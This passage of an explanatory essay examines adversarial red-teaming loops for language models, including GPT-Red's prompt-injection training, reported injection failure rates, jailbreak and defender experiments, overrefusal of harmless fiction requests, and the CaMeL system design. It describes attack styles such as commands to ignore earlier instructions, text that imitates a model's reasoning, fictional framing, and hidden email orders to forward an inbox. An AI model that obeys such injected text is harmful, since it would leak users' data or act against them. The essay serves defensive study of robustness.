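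If each attacker beats only some of the defenders and the winning pairs form a ring, the loop is probably cycling through best responses, as in matching pennies. A mixture of the saved defenders may then do better than any one of them. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red broke several of the company's earlier models, which fills in part of the second row for language models.

The whole table matters because a single match can mislead. In rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the Go experiment, the attackers did badly against the defenders they had trained on. A developer who had stopped at round 6 could have reported that the network was robust. But the attacker from round 9 also beat those three defenders, so the earlier attackers probably did badly because their training had stalled.

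For the same reason, the new attacker needs careful tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers that differed only in their training settings. Few of the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another. Attacker settings that worked against an older defender may therefore fail against a new one even if the new one is no more robust.

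The developer should also run the same attack on the original, undefended model to see how much training a successful attack normally takes. In Go, the result depended on how much the defender searched. At 256 visits, a new attacker won over 60% of its games against the nine-round defender after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker won only 4% by the end of its training, compared with the original attacker's 97%. Retraining had therefore made attacks harder to find when the defender searched more, but the loop's own last attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. The new attacker's progress had levelled off by the time its training stopped, but it might have improved with more training, since the original attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before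 it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

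## Red-teaming and retraining language models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. This method makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely, and a classifier of toxic text supplied the reward, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Also in 2022, Ziegler and colleagues had people search for violent text that a classifier missed, then retrained the classifier on what they found. In 2023, multi-round automatic red-teaming alternated between automated attacks and training on the best of the model's own answers, according to Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *CHASE*. The largest loops of 2026 train the attacker and the defender together.

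### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI published GPT-Red in July 2026. It looks mainly for prompt injections. Its training assumes an attacker with limited access, who can change one tool response, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it can alter.

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
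2. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender a limited number of times. It sees the results, revises its draft and submits one final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject an attack that breaks the rules, for example because it is too long or doesn't match the format of the tool's output. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
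5. Reinforcement learning updates both models. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task.

Without the checks in step 3, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing things that no real intruder controls. Jailbreaks need further filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

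When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack, so that the attacker had to look for each defender's weaknesses. In one run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest safety training run published by then.

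### Patching and moving on

In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist the current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions early on, and only later produced more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning.

OpenAI describes this pattern as healthy, and some of the evidence supports that. The defender's robustness on separate test attacks rose almost steadily. Later versions of the attacker also broke nearly every saved version of the defender more effectively than earlier ones did, so the attacker was not just forgetting old methods as it learned new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did worse on other defenders.

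But the curve would look the same if new strategies never ran out. As in Go, the run can't show whether the strategies are nearly exhausted, and a developer who stopped during one of the dips could have mistaken it for lasting robustness.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. To test whether this training also worked against harder attacks, OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

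Another test used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in 2025. GPT-Red could query each model while developing its attacks, and it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks people had written for the competition, once OpenAI had corrected a grading error. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer.

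The difference between these results comes partly from how OpenAI chose the attacks. The stronger half contains only attacks that had already worked well on another model, so a failure rate of up to almost 50% on the held-out sets doesn't mean that half of all injections succeed. The 4% figure doesn't measure how well a new attacker would do, either. GPT-Red could adapt its text to GPT-5.6 but had not trained against it. The checkpoint test from the previous section requires an attacker trained against the model being tested, and in Go such attackers kept succeeding. OpenAI writes that robustness "remains far from solved".

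### System cards since July 2026

In August, OpenAI updated the system card for GPT-5.6. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. The main version of GPT-5.6, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in other material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 0.21% on indirect ones, after more training of the same kind.

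OpenAI calls the test of direct attacks saturated, and has retired two older injection tests for the same reason. A saturated test can still show that a new model has become worse, but not which of two good models is better. The rate of 0.21% also comes from automated tests that OpenAI introduced with the previous model, and the defender had trained further against attackers of the same family.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1% of single attempts from a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also used Shade, an attacker built by the security company Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives results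 for models with extended reasoning on and without Anthropic's injection detectors.

| Model | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
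| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |

The stronger attacker reversed the ranking as well as changing the rates. Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 under the earlier attacker and much less robust under the stronger one. A developer who used the earlier attacker to choose between them would have picked the model that was worse at resisting the stronger attacker.

Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not an estimate of real-world risk, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used for the test. Real attackers usually don't know the exact situation and can't make hundreds of attempts without risking detection. With the detectors switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 18.21% against Opus 5 and 12.80% against Fable 5.1.

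The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may respond when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests were independent random tests, the rule of three would limit Fable 5.1's failure rate against this attacker to about 0.1%. But they came from at most 40 scenarios, and counting each scenario as one test raises the limit to about 7%. The classifier may also have left Fable 5.1 with the easier cases. Users receive the whole system, which failed more than half the time.

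### Shrinking gains

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran a much smaller loop, with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and an 8-billion-parameter defender. The attacker rewrote harmful requests so that the defender would answer them, without being given examples of known jailbreaks. Its reward multiplied a score for getting a specific and convincing answer by a score for getting one that still served the original request. If the scores had been added instead, the attacker could have earned a good reward by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one.

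Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the defender on five attack methods that it had not trained on. They scored its responses from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and detailed harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, 0.162 and then 0.115 over three rounds. They interpreted the shrinking gains as a sign that the game was converging.

Three rounds are too few to show where the score was converging. It fell by 0.207, 0.110 and then 0.047. If each later drop were 43% of the one before, as the last one was, the score would level off at about 0.08. If each later round instead removed 29% of the remaining score, as the last one did, the score would approach zero. Shrinking steps also don't show that the end point is correct, since in the repair example with $\theta - x$ they led towards a wrong value.

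The attacker's own results are mixed too. The share of its attacks that got an answer instead of a refusal rose from 51% to 62% and then to 76%, while its average score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then to 0.22. The defender refused less often but gave away less useful material. That is an improvement if the specification is to withhold useful harmful information, but not if it is to refuse every harmful request.

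Another experiment gives some support to the idea that varied attacks lead to broader repairs. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender the same way, but only on attacks from PAIR, a known method that rewrites a prompt after each refusal. This lowered the score for PAIR by 87% on one of the two test sets, but the average over all five methods by only 29%. The first-round defender, trained on attacks from their own attacker, lowered the PAIR score by 28% on the same test set and the average by 43%. Each defender was strongest against attacks that resembled its training data.

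### Rewards against blanket refusal

The first-round defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests. But it answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its attacker had often used fictional settings, and the defender had learned to treat the setting as a sign of harm. Its score on a general test of conversation also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

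Bullwinkel and colleagues built a penalty for this into the defender's reward. Every batch of training mixes harmful and harmless requests. Let $A$ be the score that a judge gives an answer for fulfilling a harmful request, and $H$ the score for being helpful on a harmless one, both between 0 and 1. The defender's training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[1 - A] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[H].$$

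A model that refuses every request scores 1 on the first term and 0 on the second, for a total of 1. Fully answering every request also gives a total of 1. To get close to 2, a model has to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Training with the larger attacker cut the defender's failure rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard set of harmful requests, and from 85.9% to 21.2% on a set with more elaborate disguises. On the collection of harmless requests where the CHASE defender answered 44%, this defender answered 93.6%, down from 95.6% before training. The two projects started from different models, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. On another collection of harmless requests, the share answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%, so the reward reduced unnecessary refusals but did not eliminate them.

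Rewards of this kind must also be designed so that the defender can't exploit them. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward for answering an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because it could otherwise have avoided a bad score by switching to a language that the judge handled poorly.

### Why an attacker falls quiet

Attacks may stop succeeding because the defender has become robust or because the attacker has stopped learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. Without this step, the final defender was less robust on average against all four sets of attacks, even though it had beaten the attacker it trained with.

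The arithmetic of the training method makes recovery difficult. All three of the academic projects described here use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same target. If attack $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \eta},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attack in the group fails and earns 0, every $A_i$ is 0 and the attacker learns nothing from the group. With 16 attacks per group and a success rate of 1%, this happens 85% of the time. At 0.1%, it happens 98% of the time. The better the defender gets, the less the attacker has to learn from, even if many undiscovered failures remain. A reward that gives partial credit for near misses helps, as does letting the attacker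 revise its drafts.

An attacker can also keep succeeding while its methods become less varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this in their loop, and Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce it with a different defender. Tava used a program to represent the meaning and wording of each attack as a point in space, then measured the average distance between attacks for the same goal. In three runs of 12 rounds each, that distance fell by 37% to 39%. Part of the fall came from the attacks getting longer, but among attacks of similar length the distance still fell by 28% to 32%. By the end, 63% of the successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case, compared with none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes.

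These loops kept finding successful attacks, and the attackers' typical success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to 40%. Tava also had no comparison with a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together caused the attackers to narrow their methods. But it shows how a loop could stop finding attacks if the defender learned to resist the method the attackers used most, even though other methods might still work.

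Suppose a defender resists nine of ten styles of attack but fails half the time on the tenth. An attacker that uses all ten equally often succeeds 5% of the time, and the chance that 100 attacks all fail is below 1%. Against the same defender, an attacker that uses the tenth style only once in 500 attempts succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the chance that 100 attacks all fail is about 90%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that keep the attacker's wording varied, but neither restored a real variety of strategies. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several defenders. OpenAI took the second approach and reports that GPT-Red's attacks remained diverse, though it bases this on reading examples.

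### Which premises hold

None of these loops has an exact verifier. Their attackers are falsifiers with a limited number of attempts, and their judges can also report failures that aren't real. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer's instructions forbid symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counts Chinese characters as forbidden, so it marks any sensible reply in Chinese as a failure. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. Training on these false counterexamples can teach the defender to refuse Chinese.

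The specification usually stays fixed within a training run, but not between models. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across cards. The set of allowed inputs also grows whenever a model gets a new tool. Nobody knows whether the specification is realizable for any given model, because an agent has to use the information in a web page while ignoring any commands in it, and the two can be hard to separate.

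The learner isn't consistent with its past counterexamples either. CHASE first trained the defender on about 800 attacks that had worked on it, but afterwards the defender refused only 48% of them. A second stage, which trained it on examples of good refusals, was meant to close that gap, but it too lowers an average loss, which doesn't guarantee that the defender refuses every attack. Training on some attacks can also weaken the defence against others. On one test set, the first-round defender refused 77% of harmful requests in translation, down from 92% for the original model. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on each new model, which can detect when an earlier repair has been lost but can't prevent the loss.

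The hypothesis space is finite but far too large to give a useful limit on the number of rounds, and the count restarts whenever a new model has a different design. So the termination theorems don't apply to these loops.

The measured gains are still evidence about risk. Training on the weaker half of the attacks made the model more resistant to the stronger half, which is hard to explain as memorising particular prompts. The fall in the attack success rate from 3.77% to 0.21% means that this family of attackers needed about 18 times as many attempts per success. That matters if attempts are expensive or likely to be noticed, but much less if an attacker can send the same message to a million agents.

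### Restricting the whole system

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, and to limit what can happen when it does. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a system, CaMeL, in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete version of the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two language models. One plans the actions from the user's request and never reads untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and passes values between the steps.

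Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a dental appointment in an email and add it to a calendar. The first model plans three steps, which are to open the email, extract a date and create a calendar entry. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the second model may be completely fooled, but the plan has no step that forwards anything. Write $u$ for the user's request and $x$ for the untrusted text. If the plan has no branches that depend on $x$, then

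$$\text{actions}(u, x) = \text{actions}(u, x') \quad \text{for all texts } x \text{ and } x',$$

where the actions are the sequence of tools that the system uses. This holds for every possible attack and however badly the second model behaves, because the text never reaches the part that chooses the actions. It doesn't require anyone to search for counterexamples. It does require the software around the models to be correct and the user's own request to be genuine.

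The equation doesn't constrain the values that the tools receive, so the hidden instruction can still make the second model return the wrong date. A wrong date in a calendar is a nuisance, but if the task is to pay an invoice, a false account number sends the money to the attacker even though the system followed the plan exactly. A system can reduce this risk by recording where each value came from and asking the user before it pays an account number taken from an email, though the user may approve a false number by mistake. If the plan contains branches, the attacker may be able to choose among them, but not add a new one. The design also doesn't stop a false summary from misleading the user, or a user from asking for harmful content.

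This protection also stops the assistant from doing some useful things. If the user says "do what my accountant's email asks", no one can plan the steps without reading the email, and a forged email would determine the actions just as an honest one would. A strict system has to refuse such a task or keep asking for permission. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL was much more secure than Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two of the defences that adaptive attacks later defeated. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness comparatively modest. The loss will be greater for people whose work is mostly acting on other people's messages.

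*Can CaMeLs Talk?* studies several agents working together, where an instruction hidden in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to another with more access. Related projects control which information may flow where, or give each agent only the permissions its task needs.

Anthropic restricts actions more loosely, which keeps more tasks possible. A detector inspects incoming text for injected instructions, and a classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. In a test of browser use with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 without these safeguards and none succeeded with them. But the attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and both safeguards are fallible classifiers, so an attacker who developed attacks against the whole system might still succeed.
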